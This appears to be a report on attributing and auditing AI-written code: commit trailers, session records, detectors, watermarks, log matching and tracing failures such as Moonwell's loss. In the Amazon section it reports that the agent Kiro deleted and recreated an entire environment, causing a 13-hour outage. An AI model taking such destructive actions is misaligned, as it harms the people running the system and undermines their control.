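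Level 4 gives another reason to identify agents. It requires two trusted people, who can be the submitter and one reviewer or two reviewers, and SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. If an agent submits code from its own bot account, two people must therefore review it, but if Dana submits the same code under her name, she counts as one of the two even if she barely looked at it. A company whose agents submit through staff accounts can reach Level 4 with one fewer independent reviewer.

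The formats compare as follows. "Copied" means that someone copies the files into another repository without their history.

| Record | Squash merge | Rebase | Code copied | Later edits by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer | Kept if the combined message includes it | Kept | Lost | Stays on the older commit |
| Plain Git note | Stays on the old commits | Left behind by default | Lost | Stays on the older commit |
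| Git AI | Combined in a new note | Rewritten for the new commits | Lost | Marks the edited lines as human |
| Agent Trace | Depends on the tool | Depends on the tool | A hash can match unchanged lines | Can mark lines as mixed |
| Session record | Intact, but may point to old commits | Same | Intact, but with no link to the copy | Does not cover the edits |
| Signed attestation | Still refers to the old commit | Same | No link to the copy | Each new commit needs its own |
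| SLSA source provenance | Covers the merged commit | Platform blocks it on the protected branch | New platform cannot vouch for the origin | New attestation for each change |

### The cost of keeping prompts

A session record contains much more than prompts. While looking for the rounding error, Dana's agent may have opened a settings file containing a database password, or printed fifty customers' invoices. Git AI scans sessions, redacts them and then saves them outside Git. Redacting before saving is sensible, but redaction software finds a password in a standard format more easily than a customer's name in the middle of a sentence.

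Prompts should never go into commit messages or notes, because they are hard to remove later. SLSA lets an organisation remove material from a repository's history only for legal or privacy reasons, and warns that doing so is damaging. Customers may no longer be able to find the version they installed, and the deleted text may survive in backups and on developers' machines.

Session records can contain personal data, which European data protection law requires a company to keep no longer than it needs to, and sometimes to erase on request. But editing a record to remove the data would change its hash, which would no longer match the one in the signed attestation. One solution is to encrypt each session with its own key and compute the hash from the encrypted file. Destroying the key then makes that session unreadable, and the hash still matches.

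The log is also a detailed account of how Dana works, including her misunderstandings. In Git AI's paid service, only the person who created a raw transcript can read it. This protects Dana, but it would obstruct an investigation after she had left the company. Team leaders also get dashboards of their team's AI use, which would make it easy to break the model rule's promise that nobody will use the record to judge performance.

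Storage is the smallest cost of keeping session logs. If 1,000 developers each ran five sessions a day for 250 days a year, and each log took up five megabytes, the logs would total about 6 terabytes a year, which is cheap to store.

Lawsuits are a more serious worry because, in the United States, the opposing side can demand relevant records, and a company that expects a lawsuit must stop deleting them. A prompt asking an agent to imitate a competitor's product would be damaging evidence, but the archive could also help a company show that its developer made no such request. Deleting logs on a routine schedule is much easier to defend than deleting them once a dispute has begun, so a company should set the schedule early.

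### A public marker and a private record

Since session records are so much more sensitive than trailers, a company should keep a public record and a private one.

The public record is only the trailer `Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:model-4.1`. It contains no prompt or session link, even when the tool would add one by default.

The private record contains the signed attestation and the session record. The company should store both on its own systems, because a vendor can delete its copy or go out of business. It should also turn off automatic deletion in its tools, or export each session before it is deleted. The attestation is small and contains little sensitive information, so the company can keep it for as long as anyone runs the software. It could delete sessions after two years, with a longer period for code that could injure someone and an exception for anything relevant to a dispute. Two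 years is a judgement, and some faults found later will have an attestation but no session. Only the people who investigate incidents should be able to open a session, and the system should log each time they do.

Customers who receive only the finished program see neither record. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* explains how a build system can copy the `Assisted-by` trailers into the attestation for the finished program. The recipient's software can ignore the extra field if it does not recognise it. The build system's signature covers only the trailers it found, so any removed before the build will be missing.

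An open-source project can seldom keep its contributors' session transcripts, because it has no claim on them and volunteers would have to guard any secrets they contain. A project that wants more detail than a commit trailer gives could accept line-level notes, which record the model and the line ranges and leave the transcript with the contributor. If a fault appears later, the maintainers can ask for the transcript, but they will get it only if the contributor has kept it and is willing to share it.

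## Checking whether the rule is followed

A hosting platform can make Dana answer the question about AI use, but it can't check whether her answer is true. If an agent wrote her code, and she deletes the trailer and answers "none", her pull request still passes. To find out whether developers answer truthfully, the company needs other evidence, such as the code itself, the AI tool's logs or a conversation with the author.

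### What the disclosures alone can tell

Counting disclosures does not measure compliance. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) covers eight mainstream scientific Python projects that all ask contributors to disclose AI use. In the median project, 4.56% of the pull requests from 2026 carried a disclosure. Neither this figure nor the Linux kernel's 10% can be converted into a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the other contributions involved AI. A high count can also mislead. In one project, half of the year's commits carried a disclosure, but one maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 disclosed commits.

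Some disclosures also give very little detail. Parreira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution*, studied a Cornell Tech graduate course in which students build interactive devices. The course allowed AI and required students to cite it as they would borrowed code. The researchers examined 203 repositories with 23,065 student commits from 2022, 2023 and 2025. They searched the README files, which teaching assistants read when grading, for names of AI tools and for sentences that credited a tool with a particular piece of work.

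The share of active repositories that named an AI tool rose from zero in 2022 to 36% in 2023 and 66% in 2025. The share that credited a tool with specific work was lower, at 23% in 2023 and 42% in 2025. The researchers found no co-author trailers from coding agents in any year. The 66% probably overstates disclosure of AI-written code, because the search also counted the names of AI models that some students built into their devices.

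Earlier interviews with the 2023 students showed that every group had used generative AI, usually more than it had disclosed. Parreira and colleagues attribute this to how the students worked rather than to concealment. They argue that citation rules suit separate, identifiable uses of a tool, while these students used AI continuously. By 2025 the course itself was putting AI instruction files in every student's repository. A note such as "Copilot was used for coding" met the requirement, but readers could not tell from it whether Copilot had written ten lines or all of them. An auditor should therefore check both that a disclosure exists and that it matches the work.

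### Detecting agents' commits without markers

If software could recognise AI-written code, a company would not need to rely on its developers' answers. Horikawa and colleagues tested whether it can, using 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established GitHub repositories. Five agents (Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules) made 169,761 of the commits, and Claude Code made 83% of those. The researchers identified the agents' commits by their attribution markers, then removed the markers from the text. They trained detectors on some repositories and tested them on others, using about 2.7 million commits from June 2025 to August 2026.

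They scored each detector by its ROC AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The best detector, which used the words in the message and the code, scored 0.859. Another, which used 32 measurements such as message length and the number of changed lines, scored 0.792. On a smaller sample, OpenAI's general-purpose model gpt-6-sol, without special training, did about as well as the 32-measurement detector.

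Most of the signal came from the commit message and the size of the change. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for human messages in the same repositories. A detector that used only the message's word count and the numbers of changed lines and files scored 0.789, almost as high as the detector that used 32 measurements. When the researchers compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size, the 32-measurement detector's score fell to 0.543, close to guessing. Detectors that used only the code scored at most 0.716.

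These detectors therefore mostly recognise a style of describing changes. Human messages have also grown longer since 2020, so the difference between them and AI-written messages may shrink. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven detectors built for ordinary prose and found that they performed poorly on code.

Detectors can also fail on agents that were not in their training data. When the researchers left out Claude Code, the word-based detector scored 0.524 on its commits. The 32-measurement detector ranked them fairly well, at 0.702, but flagged only 0.5% of them when its threshold was set on the other agents. It scored much better on Cursor, Devin and Google Jules, at 0.89 or higher, although the researchers had few commits by those agents to test. A company might therefore miss nearly all the code from an agent that its developers adopted after it bought its detector.

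A detector's performance changes over time even on familiar agents. One detector, trained on commits from June 2025 and not changed afterward, scored 0.83 on Copilot's commits in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. Around the time of the dip, fewer of Copilot's commit messages contained the standard lines that its pull requests usually leave there. A manager who relied on the detector could have mistaken the changes in its performance for changes in how much developers used Copilot.

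### How many flags would be wrong

A fairly high AUC, such as 0.859, does not measure what share of the flagged commits an agent really wrote. That share, called precision, was 0.332 for the best detector. Its recall, the share of agents' commits that it flagged, was 0.497. Both figures come from a test in which agents had made 5.9% of the commits.

In 10,000 such commits, agents made 590 and people made 9,410. The detector flags 293 (49.7%) of the agents' commits and misses the other 297. Those 293 are 33.2% of the 883 commits it flags. People wrote the other 590, which happens to equal the number of agent commits. If every commit had a different author and the company treated each flag as proof, it would correctly identify 293 people who had used agents and wrongly accuse 590 who had not.

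The detector is better than this result suggests. It flags 6.3% of human commits (590 of 9,410) and 49.7% of agent commits, so a human commit is about one-eighth as likely to be flagged. But human commits outnumber agent commits by 16 to 1, so there are about two false alarms for every agent commit correctly flagged.

If agents had made half of the commits, the same detector would produce 0.126 false alarms for each true one, and its precision would be 1 ÷ 1.126, or about 89%. In general, if agents made a share *s* of the commits, precision is *s* ÷ (*s* + 0.126 × (1 − *s*)). The table applies this formula to 10,000 commits, assuming the detector's two alarm rates stay the same.

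| Share made by agents | Agent commits flagged | Human commits flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 621 | 7% |
| 5.9% | 293 | 590 | 33% |
| 20% | 994 | 502 | 66% |
| 50% | 2,485 | 313 | 89% |

This is why results on balanced samples can mislead. Ghaleb's *AgenTag* (2026) reports that a detector separated agents' pull requests from human ones with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.85, on a sample with equal numbers of each. Horikawa and colleagues applied one unchanged detector to successive months. As Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%, precision rose from 0.028 to 0.320, though the detector had not become better at ranking commits.

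For a compliance check, the relevant figure is the share of agent work among commits without a marker. If a company's tools add a trailer by default, most agent commits already have one, so the share among the remaining commits may be close to that in the table's first row. Better compliance lowers this share further, so a larger proportion of flags are wrong.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Of the 1% of commits that the 32-measurement detector scored highest, only 31.6% were by agents, and these made up about 5% of all the agents' commits.

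The 590 is not exact because the study's labels are imperfect. "Human" meant only that a commit had no recognised marker and did not come from a known bot, so some of the false alarms may be agents' work that nobody marked. The detectors' training data also came from developers who had left the markers in place, and people who remove markers may work differently. Horikawa and colleagues do not know which way these problems bias the results.

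A detector can still help reviewers choose what to read first, because a commit it flags is 5.6 times as likely as a random one to be an agent's. But it is a poor basis for discipline. It relies heavily on message length, so many of the people it wrongly flagged would probably be those who explain their changes at length.

### Judging by eye

Some maintainers believe they can do better themselves. Mauro Carvalho Chehab wrote on the Linux kernel mailing list in July that careless AI patches are usually easy to identify by their overwritten descriptions, useless comments and needless rewrites. He suggested teaching the project's review bot to flag them, which he thought would probably be more reliable than asking people to add a tag. The October study supports his attention to descriptions, since it found most of the signal in the message. But maintainers notice only the patches that look AI-written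 and seldom learn about the AI-written ones that don't, so their experience makes detection seem easier than it is.

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, collected 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as "slop" or a similar term. Maintainers gave no explanation for most of them, and the reasons they did give ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". Contributors disclosed AI use in 14% of cases, including 1% where they did so only after a maintainer asked. The study doesn't establish how many of the others had used AI, or whether their projects required them to disclose it.

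Deno's maintainers do not penalise AI use, but they reject pull requests when they suspect a contributor has hidden it, according to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026). A wrongly suspected contributor can do little to prove that no AI was involved. The harm is limited because an open-source project may turn down any contribution. An employer that treats concealment as a false statement, as the model rule does, needs much better evidence.

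### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in generated code that someone with the right key or software can detect later. *SWaRL* (2026) describes three ways to add one. A program can replace certain pieces of code according to fixed rules, the model can slightly favour some words as it writes, or a second model can mark the finished code. Copying a file to another repository would lose a commit trailer but could keep the watermark, because the pattern is in the code.

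Code has less room for a watermark than prose does, because its syntax is strict and one changed symbol can stop a program from working. Longer code can carry a stronger watermark. In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026), programs by GPT-4.1 had room for 92 bits on average, compared with 52 bits for the shorter programs by Llama-4-Maverick. Many everyday changes, such as a three-line fix in a file that people wrote, may have too little room for a watermark.

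Watermarking code can also break it. The method in *PromptMark* (2026) kept code working in about 90% of cases, which is too few for software that people depend on. With the method Zhang, Li and colleagues present in *RoCoMark* (2026), 99.7% of programs still passed their tests. After other models had rewritten the code, their detector's average AUC was 74.2%, where guessing scores 50%. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) cites earlier theoretical work showing that a well-equipped adversary can in principle erase any robust watermark without reducing quality.

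A watermark could therefore help a company find marked code that people have copied without its history. The absence of a watermark doesn't reliably show that a person wrote the code, because the mark may not have survived and some models add none. A watermark also doesn't identify who asked for the code or show how carefully anyone reviewed it.

### Matching code to usage logs

The AI tool's own logs are better evidence, because a match identifies a particular session. Anthropic offers this kind of matching to some business customers of Claude Code. After a pull request merges on GitHub, Anthropic's software finds sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and two days after it. It compares the added lines with what Claude Code wrote and labels the pull request if at least one line matches. An auditor could list the labelled pull requests whose authors answered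 "none".

The method misses some AI use, and Anthropic describes its figures as deliberate underestimates. It doesn't count code that a developer rewrote by more than 20%, or sessions outside the time window. It covers only users in the customer's own organisation, and it isn't available to customers who have chosen not to let Anthropic keep any of their data. It can also wrongly suggest AI use, because one matching line is enough. For example, Dana might have typed a common line that an agent had also written in the same file two weeks earlier. An auditor should check how much of the change matches before raising it with her.

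Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API*, which is still in alpha, shows enterprise customers how many lines in each commit came from code completion, how many came from Cursor's agent and how many came from elsewhere. It calculates the last figure by subtraction, so it counts code that Dana pasted from a chatbot in her browser as not written by AI.

Logs cover only the tools that a company manages. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, matched Cursor and Claude Code logs to developers' GitHub accounts through their company logins. The company also had its own label for AI-written pull requests, which picked up work from tools without logs. The logs gave monthly totals for each developer, which can show that a heavy agent user has disclosed nothing, but not which pull requests needed disclosure.

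Anthropic's dashboard also ranks the top ten contributors and lets administrators download everyone's figures. To keep the model rule's promise about performance, the company should give dashboard access to a small audit team and not to the developers' managers.

### Asking the author

Developers can supply what the logs leave out. An auditor can ask Dana how she made a change and which tools she used, and compare her account with her disclosure. Parreira and colleagues learned of undisclosed AI use by interviewing students. But an interview depends on the developer's honesty.

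A different test is to ask Dana to explain the code. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in which an AI examiner questioned 247 students about specific lines of the code they had submitted. The students were allowed to use AI. Each exam had three typed questions and lasted up to 16 minutes. The scores had almost no correlation with code quality (−0.07) but a moderate one with the students' overall grades (0.42), which suggests that the exam measured something that reading the code could not.

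The examination did not establish who had written the code. The system recorded a separate verdict on authorship for staff to review, which never affected grades. In one case the code had strong signs of machine generation, but the student explained it well, scored 92 and received the verdict "authorship established". Another student, who scored 69, could not explain a line in their script and said they had not written it, and the system passed the case to staff. The second case is a good reason to ask questions, but the first shows that someone can understand code they may not have written. Nobody checked the authorship verdicts against how the students had worked.

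Failing to explain code does not prove AI use either. Sarne and colleagues cite a 2021 study, done before today's coding tools, in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the tests struggled to explain their code. Examiners also make mistakes, and all five students who appealed their examination score succeeded.

An employer can use such questions to enforce the model rule's requirement that developers be able to explain their code. Chehab wanted a similar rule for the kernel, under which contributors must understand what a patch does and why. The questions are much less useful for checking whether someone disclosed using AI.

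The main drawback of interviews is the staff time they take. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming course in which 96 students each had a 15-minute interview after every weekly assignment, or about 24 hours of interviews per round. The interviews counted for 70% of the assignment grade. Students pasted in more code than the previous year's class, a sign of heavier AI use, but their exam results did not fall. Most complaints were about scheduling and interviewer training. In another course, which Sarne and colleagues cite, 21 staff spent about 180 hours giving 628 students two five-minute examinations each, although the examinations themselves would have taken only about 105 hours.

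### An audit for a company

A company can avoid most of that effort by sampling. Suppose Dana's company randomly selects 60 merged pull requests each quarter from those whose authors answered "none". An auditor compares each one with the logs of the company's tools, then interviews the author for 15 minutes, which adds up to 15 hours of interviews. Random selection spreads the inconvenience fairly and doesn't single out people who write long messages.

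If one in twenty of the "none" answers were false, and the audit could recognise every false one, a sample of 60 would have about a 5% chance (0.95^60) of containing only true answers. Finding no false answers in the sample would therefore be fairly strong evidence that fewer than one in twenty are false. But the audit will miss AI use that left no log and that the author doesn't admit, so the number of false answers it finds is a minimum. The company should share the overall result with its staff, and use it first to fix tools that fail to add trailers and wording that people misunderstand.

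The auditor should not treat any single case as concealment before finding a matching session, showing it to the developer and hearing an explanation, because the record may be wrong or the developer may have forgotten. A detector's score should never be enough to conclude that a developer hid something, though the company could use one to pick a few extra pull requests to examine, as long as it leaves them out of the estimate.

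An open-source project can't do most of this, because the logs belong to its contributors and their vendors. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that usage data is an option only where someone controls how people use the tool, such as at the company that builds it. Maintainers can instead ask contributors to explain a change or respond to review. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) recommends asking for small signs of engagement like these before spending time on a review, but warns that if AI tools judge them, contributors may fake them as easily as they generate the code. A maintainer who asks a question specific to the project and reads the answer personally will learn whether the contributor can defend the change, but usually not whether AI wrote it.

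## Tracing a failure back to AI-written code, and what missing attribution costs

An audit checks the record while the software still works, but after a failure someone has to use it. Suppose that a year after Dana's fix, customers complain that their refunds are a cent short, and her colleague Ben investigates.

### From the faulty line to the model

Ben reproduces the error and finds the line responsible. Dana's function adds half a cent to an amount and drops any remaining fraction of a cent. That works for charges but not for refunds, because the program stores refunds as negative numbers. `git blame` first shows a colleague's later edit, and the change before it is Dana's commit. He then finds the pull request on GitHub and the reviewer who approved it.

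So far Ben has not needed to know that an AI was involved. He can fix the line, add a test for refunds, and ask Dana and the reviewer how they missed the problem.

Ben finds ExampleAgent and model-4.1 named in the commit's trailer and follows the company's attestation to the session record. The record shows that Dana asked only about invoice totals and that the agent tested its function only on positive amounts. Ben now has a better idea of what went wrong and reason to suspect that the model made the same mistake elsewhere. He runs `git log --grep="ExampleAgent:model-4.1"`, which lists every commit whose message contains that text, and opens the ones that handle money.

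| Step | What Ben learns | Without AI attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Find the faulty line | What the code does wrong | Works |
| Find the introducing commit | When the fault arrived, and under whose name | Works |
| Open the pull request | Who approved the change, and after what discussion | Works |
| Read the session record | What Dana asked for and what the agent tested | Works only if Ben can find the session another way |
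| Identify the model version | Which model wrote the function | Usually fails without the session |
| Find the model's other code | Where else to look for the mistake | Fails from the repository alone |

Without the trailer, Ben could ask Dana which session it was, or match the tool's logs to the file and the date. A company with complete logs could run the whole search in them. An open-source maintainer has no such logs and could not get past the third step.

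If a mistake always looks the same in code, Ben can search for the faulty code itself instead of searching by model, and he will also find copies that people wrote by hand. But there are dozens of ways to write a rounding function, and a missing check has no text to search for. `git blame` can't show who left out the check either, because it only shows who last changed each existing line.

### Moonwell, February 2026

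A missing step in a calculation caused the best-documented loss involving a commit that credits an AI. The loss occurred at Moonwell, a lending service on public blockchains where borrowers deposit one cryptocurrency as collateral for a loan in another. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone may repay part of the loan and take some of the collateral at a discount. Moonwell therefore depends on oracles, programs that supply it with prices.

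One form of collateral was cbETH, a token worth about 1.12 ether. To price it in dollars, the program had to multiply 1.12 by the dollar price of ether. The new configuration left out the multiplication, so from 18:01 UTC on 15 February 2026 Moonwell valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. Automated traders began seizing collateral in the same block of transactions. Rekt's *Moonwell* reports that Moonwell's risk manager noticed within four minutes and cut the borrowing limit. But correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days, so the seizures continued.

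The traders took 1,096 cbETH, and Moonwell was left with $1,779,044.83 in unpaid loans. Borrowers separately lost about $2.68 million net, spread over roughly 181 people, according to a summary of Moonwell's recovery proposal on the website of the crypto exchange MEXC.

The error was in pull request 578, which a core contributor had submitted. The commit message credited Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. Copilot and human reviewers had reviewed all four changed files, and 99.1% of the votes cast on the proposal were in favour.

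Outsiders publicised the co-author line, and it shaped how people described the loss. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) listed the case in its public monitor of AI incidents partly because the AI was explicitly named as co-author (OECD, *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell*, 2026). Without that line, the loss would probably have been seen as another pricing error, like the two that had together cost Moonwell more than $5 million in the previous four months.

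The co-author trailer covers the whole commit, so it does not prove that Claude wrote the faulty part. Rekt lists Claude's contributions to the change: handling number types, avoiding deploying the same oracle twice, removing an unused import, and adding a test that prices are above zero. None of these is the missing multiplication, although the test would not have caught the error, since a price of $1.12 passes it. Rekt nonetheless concludes that the AI made the error, and the title of the OECD entry makes the same claim. A line-level record or the session record might have shown who wrote the faulty configuration.

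Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened the criticism, saying that even senior developers could have made the mistake. Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy argued that automated tests catch such errors whoever wrote the code, and that Moonwell did not test whether prices were plausible. Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, explains the missing conversion in detail, and Moonwell could establish all of those details from the code.

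### Amazon, December 2025 to March 2026

Amazon's outages are harder to assess because its code is private. In early March 2026 its retail site failed for about six hours, and customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment", according to Fortune (2026). An internal briefing note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), citing the Financial Times.

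According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon then replied that only one of the incidents had directly involved AI tools, and that its root cause was an engineer's action, not faulty AI-generated code. That is hard to reconcile with a "trend". Somebody at Amazon must have been able to tell which changes AI had assisted, whether from markers, tool logs or the engineers' own accounts, but outsiders can't check this as they could at Moonwell, where anyone could open the commit and argue about it. The public evidence doesn't establish that AI-written code caused Amazon's retail outage.

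Amazon's remedy depends on attribution. Junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon can apply that rule only to changes it knows are AI-assisted. The rule also gives junior engineers a reason not to disclose AI use, since disclosure means waiting for approval. Amazon can offset this if its tools mark AI-assisted changes and engineers can't remove the marks.

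Amazon's cloud division suffered a 13-hour outage in December after its AI tool Kiro deleted and recreated an entire environment, according to eWeek's *Amazon’s AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website*. The agent did the damage by acting on a running system, so an investigator would need a log of its commands and permissions rather than a commit marker. A disclosure rule that covers only code would not require that log.

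### Counting vulnerabilities by their markers

Researchers at Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab do the same kind of investigation as Ben, but across thousands of projects, to find out how many published security vulnerabilities AI tools introduced. Most of these vulnerabilities have a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, and a published advisory describing the problem.

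Their method, as Vibe Security Radar documents it, starts from the repair:

1. Collect the published advisories and find the commit that fixed each vulnerability.
2. Run `git blame` on the code that the fix changed, to find the commit that introduced the flaw.
3. Check that commit for the markers of 40 AI coding tools, such as co-author trailers and bot e-mail addresses.
4. Have an AI model study the vulnerability and judge whether the marked commit really caused it or merely touched the same file.

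If a project squashed a pull request's commits into one at the merge, the researchers get the original commits from GitHub, which recovers some of the markers that squashing removes. This still depends on somebody having left a marker. Markers can also make human-written code look AI-written. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of security fixes, cautions that a tool's name can match a person's. Claude, for example, is also a person's name.

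The latest total on Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is 78 vulnerabilities for the period from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them of critical or high severity. The researchers scanned 46,831 advisories but found a fix for only 24% of them, or about 11,200. All 78 come from those 11,200, because a vulnerability is traced back from its fix.

AI may have caused more than 0.7% of the traceable vulnerabilities. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told The Register by e-mail that his team could not detect AI in the remaining cases, but that this did not make them human-written (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*).

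The count isn't a sound basis for ranking the tools either. Claude Code accounts for the most cases, but Zhao attributes this mainly to the marker it typically leaves, while Copilot's inline suggestions leave none. A company that used the radar's list to choose a coding tool would favor the tools that disclose least.

The trend is also uncertain. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports 18 cases from 2025 and 56 from the first three months of 2026, including 35 in March. More AI-written code, more markers and more searching for flaws could each produce such a rise. Searching has since increased greatly. Epoch AI (2026) reports that notable organisations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July. The July figure was roughly five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview. A count of cases from the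 summer would therefore partly measure how good AI had become at finding flaws.

Zhao argues for counting because a model repeats itself. Millions of developers use the same few models, so a flaw in one project is likely to turn up in others, and an attacker who has learned the pattern can scan thousands of repositories for it. That is a good reason for defenders to trace flaws by model. Publishing exact model versions could also help an attacker choose targets, though the risk seems minor, since someone who can scan for the flaw itself does not need the trailer.

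### Following defects through 6,299 repositories

Published vulnerabilities are a tiny part of what goes wrong in software. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* covers more ordinary defects, also using markers as the starting point. The researchers started with 587,118 candidate GitHub repositories and kept those with at least 100 stars and code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. They found confirmed AI commits from 29 tools in 6,699 of these repositories. Most tools had too few commits to compare, so the researchers tracked defects only for Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin, which reduced the sample to 302,579 commits in 6,299 repositories.

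For each commit, they ran the same code-checking programs on the files before and after the change. They attributed a problem to the commit only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. Then they looked for the same problem in the project's latest version.

They found 484,366 problems, of which 89.3% were "code smells", untidy code that is harder to maintain but may work well. Another 6.0% could make a program fail, and 4.7% were security weaknesses. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any problem, and those that did averaged more than 17 each. Of the problems the researchers could track, 22.7% were still there at the end. Problems more than nine months old had survived about as often as those from the last three months, which suggests that problems developers don't fix early tend to stay.

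These numbers are rough. Two of the researchers checked 99 of the reported problems by hand and judged about 86% to be real. In about 85% of cases, the program was right about whether a problem was still in the code. The researchers also counted a problem as gone if someone had deleted the whole file.

One of their examples follows the same path as Ben's. In Firecrawl, a web-scraping tool, the agent Devin added a line that used an undefined variable, `cache`, so the program crashed whenever it reached that line. A maintainer removed the line 42 days later. Devin both wrote the faulty line and made the commit, so the link between AI and fault is much firmer than at Moonwell. The researchers found 23,856 undefined names, and anyone with a similar project can check for them with a free tool.

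The study can't establish whether people would have done any better. The researchers deliberately left out a human comparison because some of the commits without markers were surely AI-written too. Mao and colleagues avoided this problem only by using older human code. Missing markers deprived both studies of a clean comparison group, which will become harder to find as more unmarked AI code enters public repositories.

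Khosravani and Mockus tried a comparison anyway. For each bug that a person fixed, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to that file. If agents' commits caused bugs as often as everyone else's, they would turn up in proportion to their share of the project. Claude Code's commits turned up 0.33 times as often as expected, OpenHands' 0.38 times and Aider's 0.56 times. The researchers checked this shortcut against line-by-line tracing in 357 cases, and the two methods agreed in 99% of them.

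This is evidence against marked AI commits causing unusually many bugs, but the ratios probably make the agents look better than they are. The measure includes only fixes that people made, so it misses bugs that Claude Code introduced and later repaired. Many projects started using agents late, and bugs fixed before then could not have come from an agent. The measure also counts unmarked AI commits as human.

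### How many flaws the markers miss

A simple correction for missing markers assumes that unmarked AI-written lines are as prone to flaws as marked ones. Under that assumption, if investigators find 100 flaws in marked AI-written code and 80% of all AI-written lines carry a marker, the true total is 100 ÷ 0.8 = 125. If half the lines carry a marker, the total is 200, and if only 10% do, it is 1,000.

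The calculation assumes that marked and unmarked code differ only in the marker. There is evidence that the security of code also depends heavily on how people use AI. *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real users' sessions with coding agents, found that "vibe-coded" commits, which people left almost entirely to the agent, introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for commits that a person and an agent wrote together and 0.12 for commits without AI.

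Now suppose the marked code is vibe-coded and the unmarked code is collaborative. This could easily happen, since an agent working alone usually makes the commit and adds the trailer, while a developer who reworks the agent's code often commits it by hand. At 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines, 100 flaws in marked code imply about 213,000 marked lines. If half of all AI-written lines are marked, there are also about 213,000 unmarked lines, which contain about 32 flaws at 0.15 per 1,000. The total is about 132 flaws, compared with 200 if marked and unmarked code had the same flaw rate.

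The opposite is also plausible. Careful developers may leave their markers on, while people who submit an agent's work unread to a project that bans AI may remove them. With the two rates swapped, the total is 413.

| AI-written lines with a marker | Same flaw rate in both | Unmarked code is collaborative, marked code is vibe-coded | Unmarked code is vibe-coded, marked code is collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|
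| 80% | 125 | 108 | 178 |
| 50% | 200 | 132 | 413 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 387 | 2,920 |

In general, if a share *m* of the lines is marked and unmarked lines have *r* times the flaw rate of marked ones, the total is 100 × (1 + *r* × (1 − *m*) ÷ *m*). With 80% marked, the total is between 108 and 178, whether unmarked lines have the higher or lower flaw rate. With 10% marked, it ranges from 387 to 2,920, so knowing about the 100 flaws barely helps to estimate the total. These estimates also assume that people find flaws equally often in marked and unmarked code and that *m* is known, but nobody knows *m* for public code.

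Zhao nevertheless estimates that the true number of AI-caused vulnerabilities in open-source software was five to ten times the 74 his team had confirmed at the time, or roughly 400 to 700, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. He is in effect assuming that only 10% to 20% of AI-caused vulnerabilities are in commits with a marker.

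Zhao bases his estimate on projects such as OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 security advisories. Its developers rely heavily on AI, but Zhao says they removed most of the traces, and his team could confirm only about 20 cases. That is about 7%, which would imply an even larger multiplier if AI wrote all the flaws. OpenClaw may also be an extreme case, since few projects depend on AI so heavily or remove so many markers. The confirmed cases are a minimum, so the true total is surely higher, but Zhao's multiplier is a guess.

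Zhao's team hopes to recover the missing cases by recognising AI-written code from its style, but Horikawa and colleagues' detectors did much worse on code alone than with commit messages. An organisation can do better for its own code with a random audit like the one at Dana's company. Combined with a check for flaws, the audit would let it estimate both *m* and *r* from the unmarked changes that turn out to be AI-written.

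### Does the label change anything?

After a failure, a common objection to labelling AI-written code is that people are responsible for their code whatever tool they used, so the label changes nothing. Ohtamaa's argument about Moonwell's tests is a version of this objection, as is the remark by Pashov, the auditor who publicised the co-author line, that a human decides and reviews what the AI writes.

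They are largely right about a single failure. Ben found the commit, the author and the reviewer without the trailer, and would have written the same repair with it. Moonwell's contributor was named on the pull request, and the project needed a plausibility test for prices whether a person or a model had left out the multiplication. The label can even do harm by letting engineers blame the model for code they should have tested.

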